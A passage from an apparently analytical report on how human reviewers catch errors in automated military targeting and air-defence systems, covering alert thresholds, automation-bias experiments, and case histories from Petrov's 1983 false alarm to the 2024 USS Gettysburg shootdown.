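The effect gives a detector an advantage that its detection rate doesn't measure. In the example, wrong targets are 2% of all targets but 25% of those flagged at the strict setting, so reviewers encounter errors much more often. At the sensitive setting, 9% of flagged targets are wrong. Only 4 of the 935 targets left unflagged at the strict setting are wrong, so anyone who spot-checks them is looking for something very rare.

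Rarity alone might not be enough to make the sensitive setting worse. In the experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, the share of objects that people found fell by about a quarter, from 93% to 70%, but the frequency of the objects changed much more than in the example, where it falls from 25% to 9%. Recognition in the example has to fall by about a sixth, from 70% to 59%, before the sensitive setting loses its advantage. Less time per flag would probably have to account for part of that drop.

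Analysts who rarely learn whether they were right could even make the opposite mistake and start to see errors in correct targets. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which people classified items one at a time without feedback. As one category became rarer, people began to include items in it that they would previously have left out. Reviewing flagged targets is similar in some ways. If analysts wrongly reject 5% of the correct targets they review, they lose two or three at the strict setting and about ten at the sensitive one.

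### Graded alerts and ranking

A graded alert shows the operator how likely a problem is, so that a weak warning need not interrupt urgent work. Wickens and Colcombe tested one with an extra "maybe" level for near-conflicts. It did not make pilots more accurate in either experiment, and in one it worsened their joystick control. They cite older studies that found benefits, including one in which graded alerts helped when the other task was hard. In *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, an aid gave a yes-or-no judgement with an estimate of its certainty. The aid was quite accurate, with a d′ of 3, but people used it poorly, combining its judgements with their own much less efficiently than pairs of people combined theirs.

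Ranking uses the same information without asking the operator to interpret it. Suppose analysts have 16 hours and the detector is at its sensitive setting. If they take the 215 flags in order of arrival, at 15 minutes each, they get through about 65, which contain about six errors. If they start with the most suspicious, they review the same 65 that the strict setting would have flagged, which contain 16 errors. They can continue down the list if they have time, so nobody has to set a threshold in advance.

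Ranking works only if the targets can wait. When each one needs a decision within minutes of arriving, there is no list to sort. Ranking also doesn't help catch an error that gets a normal score. For example, a school listed as a barracks in every record stays at the bottom of the list.

### Staffing and tempo

The number of analysts needed depends on how quickly targets arrive. If the 1,000 targets arrive over ten days, one analyst can review every flag at the sensitive setting in about five and a half hours a day. If they arrive in a single day, about the pace of the first US strikes on Iran in 2026, the same work requires at least three analysts on duty around the clock, compared with one at the strict setting.

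The average flag rate understates how many analysts are needed, because flags often have a common cause and arrive together. A snowfall that the model handles poorly could produce 30 flags in an hour, enough to keep eight analysts busy throughout.

A commander without enough analysts can slow the flow of targets or raise the detector's threshold. Raising the threshold lets more errors through unreviewed and makes the shortage of reviewers harder to see. Assigning two people to the same case may not help much. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts by Wolfe and colleagues to reduce misses of rare objects. These included having two people search together and forcing searchers to slow down, neither of which worked.

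### Thresholds that vary with stakes

The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) recommends much lower error rates in scenarios where errors do more harm. A detector can therefore be set to flag grave cases on weaker evidence than it requires for the rest, in line with the earlier referral rule.

Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 targets are close to homes, schools or hospitals, and that the error rate is 2% both for these and for the rest. Using the sensitive setting for the 100 and the strict one for the other 900 gives about 80 flags, or 20 hours of work. That is four hours more than using the strict setting for everything, but it cuts the chance of missing any given error among the 100 from 20% to 5%.

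However, only 9% of the flags on those 100 targets are right, so the gravest cases also have the most false alarms. Reviewers would need to know why and have enough time for each flag. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports that rewards reduced the tendency to miss rare objects, which is some evidence that people search harder for what they know to be important. A school recorded as a barracks would still get the strict threshold.

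### Planted errors

Supervisors can make errors less rare by planting some. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) mixed in cases with known answers and told participants afterwards whether they had been right. Participants then missed fewer rare objects, but the benefit depended on how often the planted cases contained the same kind of object. Only one of the seven attempts by Wolfe and colleagues worked. It similarly inserted short periods in which the object was common and searchers received feedback, but it also increased their false alarms.

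An army could measure the recognition rate by planting wrong targets in its review queue, provided that it reliably removed them before anyone could approve a strike. The choice between the two settings depends on this rate, and the example used an invented figure for lack of a measured one. The measurement would apply best to the kinds of error that somebody had thought to plant, and many corner cases are not among them.

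## Do people catch more errors when the system warns them?

Warnings can help people catch a system's errors, but the gains in experiments have been modest and uneven. People tend to do better when they know how reliable the system is, or know that it has withheld its answer. They may do worse if the system also shows them its doubtful answer, or if they have to decide quickly. Much of the evidence comes from volunteers who sorted pictures or played infantrymen in simulations, at no risk to themselves.

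### Trust, agreement and errors stopped

Researchers who study warnings may measure trust, agreement or errors stopped. Trust is how dependable people say a system is. Agreement, which many papers call reliance or compliance, is how often people follow the system's output. Errors stopped are the wrong outputs that people reject. Only this last measure is directly relevant to the end-to-end catch rate.

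A warning can change how often people agree with the system, how much they trust it, or how many of its errors they catch, without changing the other two. Suppose software nominates 100 targets, 10 of them wrong, and two analysts each reject 10. One analyst rejects the 10 wrong targets. The other picks at random and, on average, rejects one wrong target and nine correct ones. Both analysts agree with the software 90% of the time, and both might give it the same trust score on a questionnaire.

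Most methods of measuring trust are subjective, according to *Understanding Reliance and Trust in Decision Aids for UAV Target Identification*. In a US Army experiment with aviators, trust questionnaires were not enough to predict how the aviators used automation, and a higher workload made them comply with it more. CSET's *Trusted Partners* says that defence research has concentrated on technical features meant to build trust, such as transparency, and has paid less attention to how people and machines work together.

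### Telling soldiers how reliable an aid is

The experiments most like combat concern soldiers deciding whether to shoot. Canada's defence research agency studied this problem in the 2000s, partly to reduce fratricide, the killing of soldiers by their own side. Bryant (2009) summarises the results in *Combat Identification (15au)*.

Several of the experiments simulated an aid mounted on a rifle. The real device sends a laser signal to the person in the soldier's sights, and a transponder on a friendly soldier's helmet replies. A reply identifies the person as a friend, but if there is no reply, the person could be an enemy, a civilian or a friend whose transponder has failed.

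The chance that someone who gives no reply is an enemy depends on how often the transponders work. Suppose a soldier meets 50 friends and 50 enemies. If the transponders work for 80% of friends, 10 friends and all 50 enemies give no reply, so 83% of those who give no reply are enemies. If the transponders work for only 60% of friends, 20 friends give no reply and the share of enemies drops to 71%.

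A soldier who wants to minimise the expected cost of mistakes should shoot a silent person only if

P(what the soldier sees | enemy) / P(what the soldier sees | friend) > (friends / enemies among silent people) × (cost of shooting a friend / cost of missing an enemy)

With equal costs, the right-hand side is 10/50, or 0.2, for the better aid and 20/50, or 0.4, for the worse one, so the soldier should require visual evidence twice as strong with the worse aid. The costs are probably unequal in reality, but the factor of two holds as long as they don't depend on the aid.

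Wang, Jamieson and Hollands used this kind of calculation to measure reliance. They compared each participant's actual readiness to shoot with the best possible readiness for that aid, to see whether the participant relied on it too much or too little. Participants had difficulty estimating the aid's reliability themselves. When the researchers told them the true figure, their trust and reliance became appropriate to it.

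That is encouraging, but more appropriate reliance doesn't necessarily mean fewer shots at friends. The d′ measure from the alarm experiments separates sensitivity, here the ability to tell enemies from friends, from readiness to shoot:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

Here H is the share of enemies a participant shoots, F is the share of friends, and z converts each share into a position on the standard normal curve. Someone who shoots 45 of 50 enemies and 10 of 50 friends has a d′ of 2.1. A more cautious participant who shoots 40 enemies and 5 friends has the same d′, despite shooting half as many friends. Bryant reports that reliance improved in the first experiment but doesn't say how many friends were shot.

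In the same experiment, participants who believed the aid was more reliable trusted it more, and those who trusted it more relied on it more. The direct link between belief and reliance was weak. Bryant infers that belief affects behaviour through trust, although correlations alone can't establish that.

A second experiment varied how the aid was activated and how it displayed its result. These changes affected participants' trust but generally not their reliance. A designer who used only questionnaires would have overestimated how much the changes mattered.

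Neyedli, Hollands and Jamieson then showed participants the aid's reliability, in one display as a symbol that faded and broke up as reliability fell, and in another as a proportion. Participants relied on the aid more appropriately when a single display combined its reliability with its identification of the target. The fading symbol also increased sensitivity. Of the Canadian results, this is the best evidence that a warning can help people distinguish friends from enemies instead of only making them more or less willing to shoot, though Bryant doesn't give the size of the gain.

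Knowing about a defect does not always let a soldier make up for it. In another Canadian simulation, participants had a display showing where friendly troops were. A 10-second delay in its updates greatly reduced its benefit, whether or not participants knew about the delay. A soldier who knows that a position is ten seconds old still doesn't know where the person has gone.

### Live fire and expected threats

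*The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability* (Kogler, 2003) tested an aid for identifying friends and enemies. Twelve American military police soldiers fired live rifle rounds at pop-up targets, with ten enemies and five friends in each scenario. Friends and enemies wore different camouflage patterns, and the soldiers wore goggles that let through 75%, 10% or 2% of the light. The aid was right either 100% or 60% of the time.

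The aid's reliability strongly affected how many friendly targets the soldiers shot (p < 0.001), and the size of the effect depended on how well they could see. Kogler found no significant effect on the number of enemies they missed, although a moderate one could easily go undetected with twelve people. The aid did not slow the soldiers down enough to matter in practice. The experiment tested the effect of an aid's quality rather than the effect of a warning about it, but it supports the idea that friendly-fire errors are especially sensitive to the information an aid provides.

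Monfort, a psychologist who worked with the US Army's night-vision directorate, reports that unreliable augmented-reality cues, which overlay information on what a soldier sees, harmed performance differently depending on the type of error in the cues. Some aspects of performance did not suffer.

A warning about danger can have a different effect from a warning about the system. In the Canadian project, 28 army reservists patrolled a simulated village in four blocks of 12 encounters. Before each block they read a short briefing, and the researchers varied whether it mentioned a general threat. When the reservists expected a threat, they reported more people as hostile but did not become significantly better at detecting those who were. They also misidentified slightly more friends and neutral people as hostile, though this increase was only marginally significant.

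Flags in a targeting system need careful wording because an operator might read "high-risk target" as evidence that the person in the picture is dangerous, when the intended meaning is that a mistake would be grave. "Identification uncertain: possible ambulance" is harder to misread and suggests what to check.

People also struggle with unusual cases. In a simulation by Bryant and Smith, participants shot more friends when friends sometimes had a conspicuous feature normally associated with enemies. When the enemies' features were uncertain, participants hit fewer enemies but did not shoot more friends.

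### When a system withholds its answer

Some AI systems withhold doubtful answers and hand those cases to people. When designing such a system, developers often estimate people's accuracy on those cases from labels that people gave while working alone. In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) tested whether people's accuracy depends on what the system tells them when it hands over a case.

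The researchers used photographs from automatic cameras in the Serengeti, and the task was to decide whether each one contained an animal. The animal might be far away, half out of the frame or camouflaged, so the task is somewhat like searching drone footage for vehicles. The model gave each picture a score between 0 and 1, and the system withheld its answer when the score fell between two thresholds. The researchers set the thresholds so that the system referred about 1% of pictures to people. They estimated that people would have about 1,000 pictures a month to check, which would take at most three hours, compared with 302 hours for all 109,000.

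In the experiment, 198 people recruited online each judged 80 of the referred pictures. With each picture, they saw a notice that the model had deferred, the model's guess, both, or neither. The researchers chose the pictures so that the model's guess was right on exactly half of them.

| What participants saw with the picture | Share they judged correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 58.4% |
| A notice that the model had deferred | 61.9% |
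| The model's guess | about 56.5% |
| Both | about 59% |

The last two figures follow from averages that Bondi and colleagues report. The notice alone gave the best result, possibly because people inferred that the picture was difficult, so they concentrated harder. The researchers did not measure how long people took, so they could not check this explanation.

Showing the guess did more harm than good. Seeing it without a notice raised accuracy by 5.1 percentage points when it was right, but lowered accuracy by 8.7 points, to 41.9%, when it was wrong, which is worse than tossing a coin. Participants had usually already agreed with the model on pictures it got right, so seeing the guess could correct few of them. They were more divided on pictures it got wrong, so it could mislead more of them. The guess also influenced participants more when they were unsure, raising their agreement with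 it by 11.6 points on pictures where they had little confidence and by 4.5 points where they had more.

Participants were right on only about half of the pictures that the model got wrong, even when they saw the notice instead of the guess. The notice therefore seems to have helped mostly on pictures that the model would have got right. Total accuracy went up, but there is little sign that people became better at correcting the model's errors.

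If operators recognised only half of the flagged errors they noticed, instead of the 70% in the first invented example, the catch rate would drop from 45% to 32%. People can reach 50% on a yes-or-no question by guessing, but they would then also reject half of the correct outputs. An image analyst with a second sensor or more time should do better than the volunteers, who had only the picture.

Two specialists who worked with the Serengeti pictures took the same test. The notice helped both of them, but combining it with the guess affected them somewhat differently. Bondi and colleagues don't expect their exact pattern to hold for other pictures, uses or levels of expertise. But the experiment provides good evidence for their more general conclusion that a developer can't assume people will be as accurate on referred cases as they were when they worked alone.

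### Explanations and forced delays

A system can also explain its answer, for example by highlighting the part of a picture that most influenced it. The explanation could reveal a bad reason, such as that the model identified a "tank" from the road beneath it. But *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, a 2021 study by Gagan Bansal and colleagues, found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. People did better with the AI than without it, but adding explanations did not improve their results further.

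Explanations also take time to read. *From Explainable AI to Human-Centered System Reliability* (Wilchek, Luther and Batarseh, 2026) argues that common approaches depend on qualitative assessments or offline explanations, which are poorly suited to urgent physical work. It is a position paper by US Army and university researchers, not an experiment, but the objection is reasonable for a soldier who has seconds to respond.

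Another approach is to make people think before they follow the system. In *To Trust or to Think*, also from 2021, Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested three ways to do this with 199 participants. One made people wait for the AI's suggestion, one asked for their own decision first, and one showed the suggestion only on request. Together, these designs reduced overreliance compared with displaying the suggestion and an explanation. Participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most. An armed force that chose software based on operators' preferences could therefore reject the version that best protected them from errors.

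Asking for an independent judgement first also fits the result from the Serengeti, where seeing a doubtful guess did harm. An analyst could record whether a picture shows a tank or an ambulance before seeing the model's label, and the software could flag any disagreement. This works only if the analyst can judge the picture without the model.

The average effect of adding a person may be disappointing even without a deadline. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, a 2024 meta-analysis by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, combined 370 results from 106 experiments. People with AI did better than people alone, but on average they did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the person or the AI alone. Neither explanations from the system nor statements of its confidence made a significant difference.

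Combining people with AI tended to improve performance when people were better than the AI at the task, and to reduce it when the AI was better. This could be because people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to overrule the machine. The finding gives some support to referring to people only the cases they handle better than the AI. But the meta-analysis covers many civilian tasks, and it measures overall performance, so a combination with a lower average score might still prevent more of the most serious errors.

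### Deadlines

Deadlines make it harder to get people to slow down. *There is no battlefield exception to human-centered AI* (Gupta, 2026), an opinion article in the Stanford Daily, describes experiments by researchers at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School. Users followed an AI assistant about three-quarters of the time when it was wrong, and they reported higher confidence in their answers even after it had misled them. A 30-second limit roughly tripled the odds that they would follow a faulty answer instead of overriding it.

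Tripling the odds that people follow a wrong answer raises the share who follow it by a factor of less than three. If three in four people follow a wrong answer without a limit, the odds are 3 to 1. Tripling them gives 9 to 1, so nine in ten people would follow it, and the share who resist would fall from 25% to 10%. These figures are only an illustration, because Gupta does not give the starting share.

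The rise in confidence may matter as much as the errors, because an operator who feels certain has no reason to ask a colleague or request another picture. The users in these experiments were not soldiers, and Gupta doesn't mention any warning about which answers were doubtful. The results suggest what can happen without warnings, but they don't show how much a warning would help under the same time limit.

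The deadline in a targeting cell may also limit which remedies are practical. A compulsory 30-second pause on each of the 215 flags in the earlier example would add less than two hours to 54 hours of review. But for an analyst with three minutes per case, the same pause would take up a sixth of the available time. It might still be worthwhile if the analyst spends it looking at the evidence, but if the analyst just waits for it to end, it only leaves less time for review.

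Gupta also cites Stanford research showing that drivers need time to readapt when they take back control from an automated car. A person supervising a weapon "on the loop" may face a similar problem, since a warning can come after a long period with no need to intervene.

### Who takes part

Soldiers differ from the people who usually take part in experiments. *Leading the Convoy* compared how 126 undergraduates and 29 members of US special operations forces chose a convoy route when a human adviser and an automated tool disagreed. The average student was 19 and the average soldier 38. The soldiers' greater experience could help them notice bad advice, but it could also make them quicker to dismiss good advice, so researchers can't assume that professionals would do better.

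Small military samples make it hard to tell whether soldiers and students differ in how often they follow an aid. If half of 29 soldiers follow it, the margin of error on that share is about 18 percentage points either way. If half of 126 students follow it, the margin is about 9 points. A 10-point difference between the groups could easily be due to chance.

Experience with AI also affects how much people trust its advice, though the relationship is apparently not linear. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, a 2024 study, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn gave 9,000 adults in nine countries an aircraft-identification task in a national-security setting, with advice from a human or an AI. Those with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust the algorithm. Automation bias appeared among people who knew a little more, and levelled off among those who knew the most. Task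 difficulty, overconfidence and claims about the adviser's competence also affected the results.

A short introductory course might turn sceptical operators into overconfident ones. The study can't establish that, because it compared people who already had different amounts of experience and may have differed in other ways. Still, it suggests that armies should test operators after training instead of assuming that more familiarity always improves judgement.

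### How common the errors are

Experimenters often make errors common so that they can study enough of them. This can change which design looks best. In the Serengeti experiment, the model's guess was wrong half the time. If people react to right and wrong guesses in the same way whatever their frequency, the effect of showing the guess is

change in accuracy = 5.1a − 8.7(1 − a) percentage points

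where a is the share of referred cases on which the guess is right. The result is negative when a is below 63% and positive above it. In the full set of pictures that the system would have referred, the guess was right 57.7% of the time, so showing it would still have done slight harm.

In the targeting example, only a quarter of the flags at the strict setting are on real errors, so the software's answer is right on 75% of the flagged targets. The formula then gives a gain of about 1.7 points in average accuracy when reviewers see the answer. Of the 65 flagged targets, they would correctly approve two or three more of the 49 good ones but would also let one or two more of the 16 wrong ones through to the next stage. If a mistaken strike is much worse than a cancelled one, the software should still hide its answer at first.

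Because people also miss rare errors more often, they may stop fewer in practice than in a balanced test.

The same problem affects the rifle-mounted aid. If a soldier with the better aid meets 90 friends and 10 enemies instead of 50 of each, 18 friends and all 10 enemies will be silent, so only 36% of silent people will be enemies, down from 83%. A soldier who had learned to interpret silence in the balanced simulation would be far too ready to shoot.

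### The absence of danger

The Serengeti volunteers received a flat £7, so their pay did not depend on their accuracy. Kogler's soldiers fired real bullets, but at targets that did not fire back. Danger changes how much each mistake matters. If a soldier comes to fear a missed enemy five times as much, the formula for shooting a silent person requires only a fifth as much evidence. A greater fear of killing a comrade would raise the requirement. An experiment that pays participants by the point can only roughly reproduce these stakes.

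Stress may also impair perception and attention, which would reduce sensitivity as well as shift the decision to shoot. But people may take flags more seriously when lives are at stake than when they are sorting photographs of zebras. Laboratory results could therefore overstate or understate the benefit of flags in combat. An army could narrow this uncertainty by running field exercises at combat pace and comparing how many planted errors its operators stop with and without flags.

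## What happened when air-defence and early-warning systems were wrong?

Air-defence and missile-warning crews have had to judge a machine's output within minutes and with lives at risk. In 1983 a Soviet officer rejected a false report of a nuclear attack. American crews shot down an airliner in 1988, two friendly aircraft in 2003 and one of their own Navy's jets in 2024. In each case there was evidence against an attack, but the people who had to decide did not always receive it or believe it.

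These older systems were mostly rule-based. Engineers wrote the conditions for an alarm or a label, such as a certain speed and angle of descent, instead of training a model on examples. When a rule fails, engineers can usually find and rewrite it, which is much harder with a neural network. But rules and trained models both fail in conditions their designers did not plan for, and the operator has much the same problem with either.

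### The Soviet false alarm of 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a siren went off in a bunker south of Moscow where Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov and his staff checked warnings from a new satellite system. Within minutes, the system had reported five American missile launches. It rated the alert's reliability as "highest", according to *Stanislav Petrov*, a BBC interview from 30 years later.

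A corner case probably caused the false alarm. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, calculate that the satellite, a missile field in Montana and the sun were exactly in line when the alarm occurred. Designers had chosen a shallow viewing angle to keep out background light. Near the autumn equinox, however, high clouds could reflect sunlight at that angle into the infrared sensors, which were designed to detect the glow of rocket exhaust. The presence of those clouds is an informed guess.

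Petrov gave several reasons for doubting the alert. In The Washington Post's *'I Had A Funny Feeling In My Gut'* (1999), he said that his superiors had often told him to expect a massive attack, and that nobody starts a war with five missiles. He also knew that the Soviet Union had rushed the system into service, and he called it "raw". Ground-based radar showed nothing. He told the BBC that the strength of the alert made him suspicious, because it had passed 28 or 29 checks and he was not sure that was possible.

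The radar was independent of the satellites, but the lack of missiles on radar was weak evidence against an attack when Petrov made his decision. Forden and colleagues estimate that radar gave Soviet leaders up to 15 minutes of warning and the satellites perhaps 30, so missiles would have appeared on radar about 15 minutes after the satellites detected them. Petrov decided in less than five minutes, when the radar would have shown nothing even if an attack had been under way.

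Petrov learned more from the number of missiles. If, to use invented numbers, only 1 in 100 real attacks would begin with five missiles but half of all false alarms would show five, then seeing five would multiply the odds of a false alarm by 50. The weakness of this reasoning is that it relied on what he had learned about American plans and would have led him to dismiss a real but limited attack.

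The BBC reports that a group of "satellite radar operators", who also watched the American missile forces, told Petrov they had registered no missiles. If they could see the launch sites directly, their report was much stronger evidence than the lack of a detection by ground radar. But the protocol required him to decide from the computer's readout. He told the Associated Press that he was "only 50/50" when he reported a false alarm to his commander (*Russian who 'saved the world' recalls his decision as 50/50*, Los Angeles Times, 2015).

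Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, suggests that Petrov is the kind of person people have in mind when they want a human in the loop. But Petrov could neither order nor forbid a launch, and an alert had already gone to the general staff automatically. Vladimir Dvorkin, a retired Russian general, told the Associated Press that the leadership would have waited for radar confirmation anyway. Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, says in Korducki (2025), *The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon*, that false alarms were relatively common and that the final decision to fire would have come only after nuclear explosions on Soviet soil.

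Podvig's earlier paper, *Russian Early-Warning System and Danger of Inadvertent Launch* (2003), supports this view. It argues that the Soviet Union built its warning system to detect a massive attack and never made launching on warning its main plan. The BBC's statement that retaliation was almost certain therefore looks too strong. Petrov recognised the error, but if he had not, other people and procedures would probably have prevented a retaliatory launch.

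An earlier American false alarm was easier to recognise than Petrov's because its contradictory numbers inadvertently signalled a fault. PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* describes displays that showed two missiles, then none, then 200, while different command posts saw different numbers. Officers checked the raw sensor data and found no launches, and investigators later traced the fault to a single computer chip. Petrov's alert had no such contradictions, because the sensor really was receiving bright light.

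Soviet engineers rewrote the program that was supposed to filter out reflections. They also appear to have added a satellite that viewed the missile fields from a very different angle, so that at least one view would always be free of glare. A second view would be just as useful to a machine-learning system, because an out-of-distribution (OOD) detector could give a normal score to a reflection that closely resembles rocket exhaust.

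### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

On the night of 22 March 2003, a US Army Patriot battery destroyed a Royal Air Force Tornado that was returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The British inquiry, published as *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (UK Ministry of Defence, 2004), found that as the Tornado began its descent, its flight profile matched Patriot's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar signals. A symbol on the Patriot crew's screen showed such a missile coming straight at them.

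The computer's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles were very broad because engineers had based them on the many such missiles available worldwide. The inquiry concluded that the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq. An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector might not have helped here either, because the Tornado met the criteria.

A second check, identification friend or foe (IFF), also failed. IFF equipment sends a radio query to an aircraft, and a friendly aircraft's transponder replies with a code. The Tornado's transponder didn't reply. The inquiry concluded that it had a fault, most likely a loss of power, and that some power failures gave the aircrew no warning. Procedures existed for flying without IFF, but the crew could not use them without knowing about the fault. The battery also lacked the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted form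 of IFF that all coalition aircraft in Iraq used.

Patriot treated the missing reply as one sign of a hostile missile. A missing reply is a less reliable sign when friendly equipment fails often, and the same applies to the silent transponders in the Canadian rifle experiments.

The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. The Cove's *Lessons Learned*, from an Australian Army website, puts the time from classification to destruction at three minutes. The crew's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach their headquarters only through a radio relay at a nearby battery. The inquiry thought a fuller picture of the airspace would have made them more likely to recognise the Tornado. It also found that Patriot training taught crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, but had not focused on identifying false alarms.

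The crew could have held fire, and the Tornado would probably have been reclassified as its path changed. But they believed that a missile was heading for them, so they fired in self-defence, as the rules of engagement allowed, and killed two allies.

The inquiry says the battery was operating "autonomously", meaning that it was separated from headquarters, but the crew launched the missile. Kahn and colleagues similarly report that in some of the 2003 incidents Patriot was in a semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed a wrong identification, though they don't say which incidents. By contrast, Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* judges that automation and its speed were probably enough to cause the Tornado's loss. Both descriptions can be true if the person's approval adds almost no scrutiny. John Hawley, an Army psychologist with 35 years' experience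 of Patriot, says in Breaking Defense that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is fully automated in practice.

In April, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports that operators at two batteries and a command centre had all mistaken the jet for an Iraqi missile. According to Breaking Defense, the Army had already introduced safety measures after the Tornado's loss, meant to put people firmly in control. Involving more people gave little extra protection if they all relied on the same kind of radar data and the same classification rules.

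Friendly aircraft also far outnumbered enemy missiles. The Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel cited by Brookings, counted nine ballistic missile attacks that Patriot might have had to counter in the first 30 days, and 41,000 aircraft sorties. If every sortie had passed within Patriot's view and the system had misclassified 1 in 10,000, it would have produced about four false threats alongside the nine real attacks. The mix of objects in the sky had changed as the coalition gained control of the air, which would be a label shift for a trained model.

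The Defense Science Board found a series of human and machine failures behind the incidents, including displays, software and operating procedures that did not suit the mission. *Machine Failing* (2024), an article in the Texas National Security Review, emphasises how armed forces buy and develop software. It describes another Patriot failure, in which a computer tracked missiles less precisely the longer it ran. Specialists knew about the fault and had written a patch, but gave it low priority because they doubted that operators would run the computer for so long without a reboot. A simple runtime monitor could have fixed the problem, which better crew training would not have, by warning the crew when the computer had been on for too many hours.

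### USS Vincennes

In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing nearly 300 people. Unlike in the Patriot cases, the ship's combat system, Aegis, appears to have been right. Kahn and colleagues report that it correctly identified the aircraft as civilian and climbing, but the crew reported a descending military aircraft, which looked like an attack.

The crew of USS Vincennes had reasons to expect an attack. Their ship was fighting Iranian ships at the time, intelligence had warned of an assault that weekend, and an Iraqi jet had hit another American ship, USS Stark, a year earlier. The Canadian reservists who reported more people as hostile after a briefing on threats made a similar mistake under far less stress.

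The crew could have checked the altitude again or held fire, but they had only minutes. Their report of a descent contradicted the ship's own data, and Kahn and colleagues mention no alert about the conflict. Software could in principle compare a reported descent with the recorded altitudes and flag the difference, without having to identify the aircraft or recognise it as unusual.

The verdict that Aegis "worked correctly" may be too generous, since a system can store the right altitude and still present it in a way that people under stress misread. *Machine Failing* also treats Vincennes as a case of flawed software development. Even so, the case shows that people with authority over a system can introduce errors as well as remove them. Suppose a system identifies 98 of 100 aircraft correctly, and the crew corrects one of its two errors but overrides three correct identifications. The end-to-end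 catch rate would be 50%, but the total number of errors would rise from two to four.

### USS Gettysburg

The most recent of these shootdowns involved a later generation of the same system. On the night of 21–22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two F/A-18 Super Hornets returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. One missile destroyed a jet just after its two crew members ejected. The other deactivated before reaching the second jet, as The Washington Times (2025) reports from the Navy's investigation.

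The strike group had attacked Houthi targets in Yemen for the first time a few hours earlier, and had then come under attack from drones and cruise missiles. During the fighting, a new shift took over in Gettysburg's combat information centre, unaware that the ship's IFF system was malfunctioning. Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* adds that Link 16, the network through which ships and aircraft share tracks, kept dropping out, and that radars on the ship and an early-warning aircraft had problems.

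As a result, the jets appeared on the ship's screens as "unknown". The investigation, quoted in The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025), found that the team believed the jets were enemy anti-ship cruise missiles and that "multiple data points" should have indicated they were friendly aircraft.

Gettysburg's equipment failed to recognise friendly jets and the crew judged them hostile, whereas in Kuwait Patriot's computer had labelled the Tornado hostile and the crew had accepted the label. "Unknown" was a fair description of what the ship's equipment could establish, and the crew could have treated it as a signal to check further. The equipment was still a serious part of the problem. According to The Aviationist, the Navy later spent $55 million correcting deficiencies in Aegis.

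Navy crews use the code word "Bittersweet" for possible friendly fire, but Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that commanders saw the danger too late for that call to prevent the shootdown. Defense-Aerospace describes a message on a voice circuit, "Stop shooting at us", and says that word of a possible friendly-fire incident was spreading while the ship could still fire. To be useful at that point, a flag has to reach the person who can stop the missile faster than ordinary reports travel.

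The Navy blamed people and organisation as well as equipment. In a statement quoted by Janes, it cited too little joint training between the ship and its strike group, poor cohesion across the group, and a lack of "forceful backup" (colleagues speaking up firmly to stop a mistake) on the cruiser. According to Task & Purpose, investigators called the captain's decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent" and found that action at several levels could have prevented it. A simple improvement would be to keep a known fault, such as the broken IFF, on the screen until someone repairs it, so that the warning does not depend on a handover between tired crews.

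### How the Army and Navy use similar machines

Kahn and colleagues compare Patriot and Aegis and show that the two systems offer nearly the same choice of modes. Operators can identify each radar track themselves or let the computer do it. The computer can recommend targets for a person to engage, or fire at anything that meets preset conditions unless a person stops it. The US Army, which operates Patriot, and the US Navy, which operates Aegis, chose to use these options differently.

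Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement Patriot's default, partly because a ballistic missile leaves little time to decide. Critics said Army training emphasised rote drills over judgement. In the Navy, several qualified sailors help identify a track, and they can do it by hand even when Aegis is in an automatic mode.

A Navy training manual from 1991 also warned crews that IFF equipment might be malfunctioning and told them to send aircraft to inspect a contact that did not reply. But if time was short, the manual said, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy". The instruction therefore favoured shooting even though the equipment might be at fault. The Gettysburg crew made the same kind of inference 33 years later, although it is unclear whether the manual's wording still applied.

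Kahn and colleagues conclude that an organisation's training and rules can create automation bias, and that neither service's approach removes the risk of a disaster. Ships and land batteries have different crews and missions, so the comparison is not a controlled test. It still makes it hard to argue that more automation or more human control is generally safer, because Patriot operators accepted wrong identifications and the Vincennes crew replaced a correct one with a wrong one.

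### Common features and missing rates

The four best-documented cases went wrong, or were saved, at different points:

| Case | Evidence against an attack | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet alarm, 1983 | Only five missiles, and no confirmation from other observers | Petrov used it and rejected the alert |
| Tornado, 2003 | A wider picture of the airspace | The crew had no direct link to it |
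| Vincennes, 1988 | A climbing civilian track in the ship's own system | The crew misread it |
| Gettysburg, 2024 | Several signs of friendly aircraft, and a known IFF fault | The crew missed the signs, and the new shift did not know of the fault |

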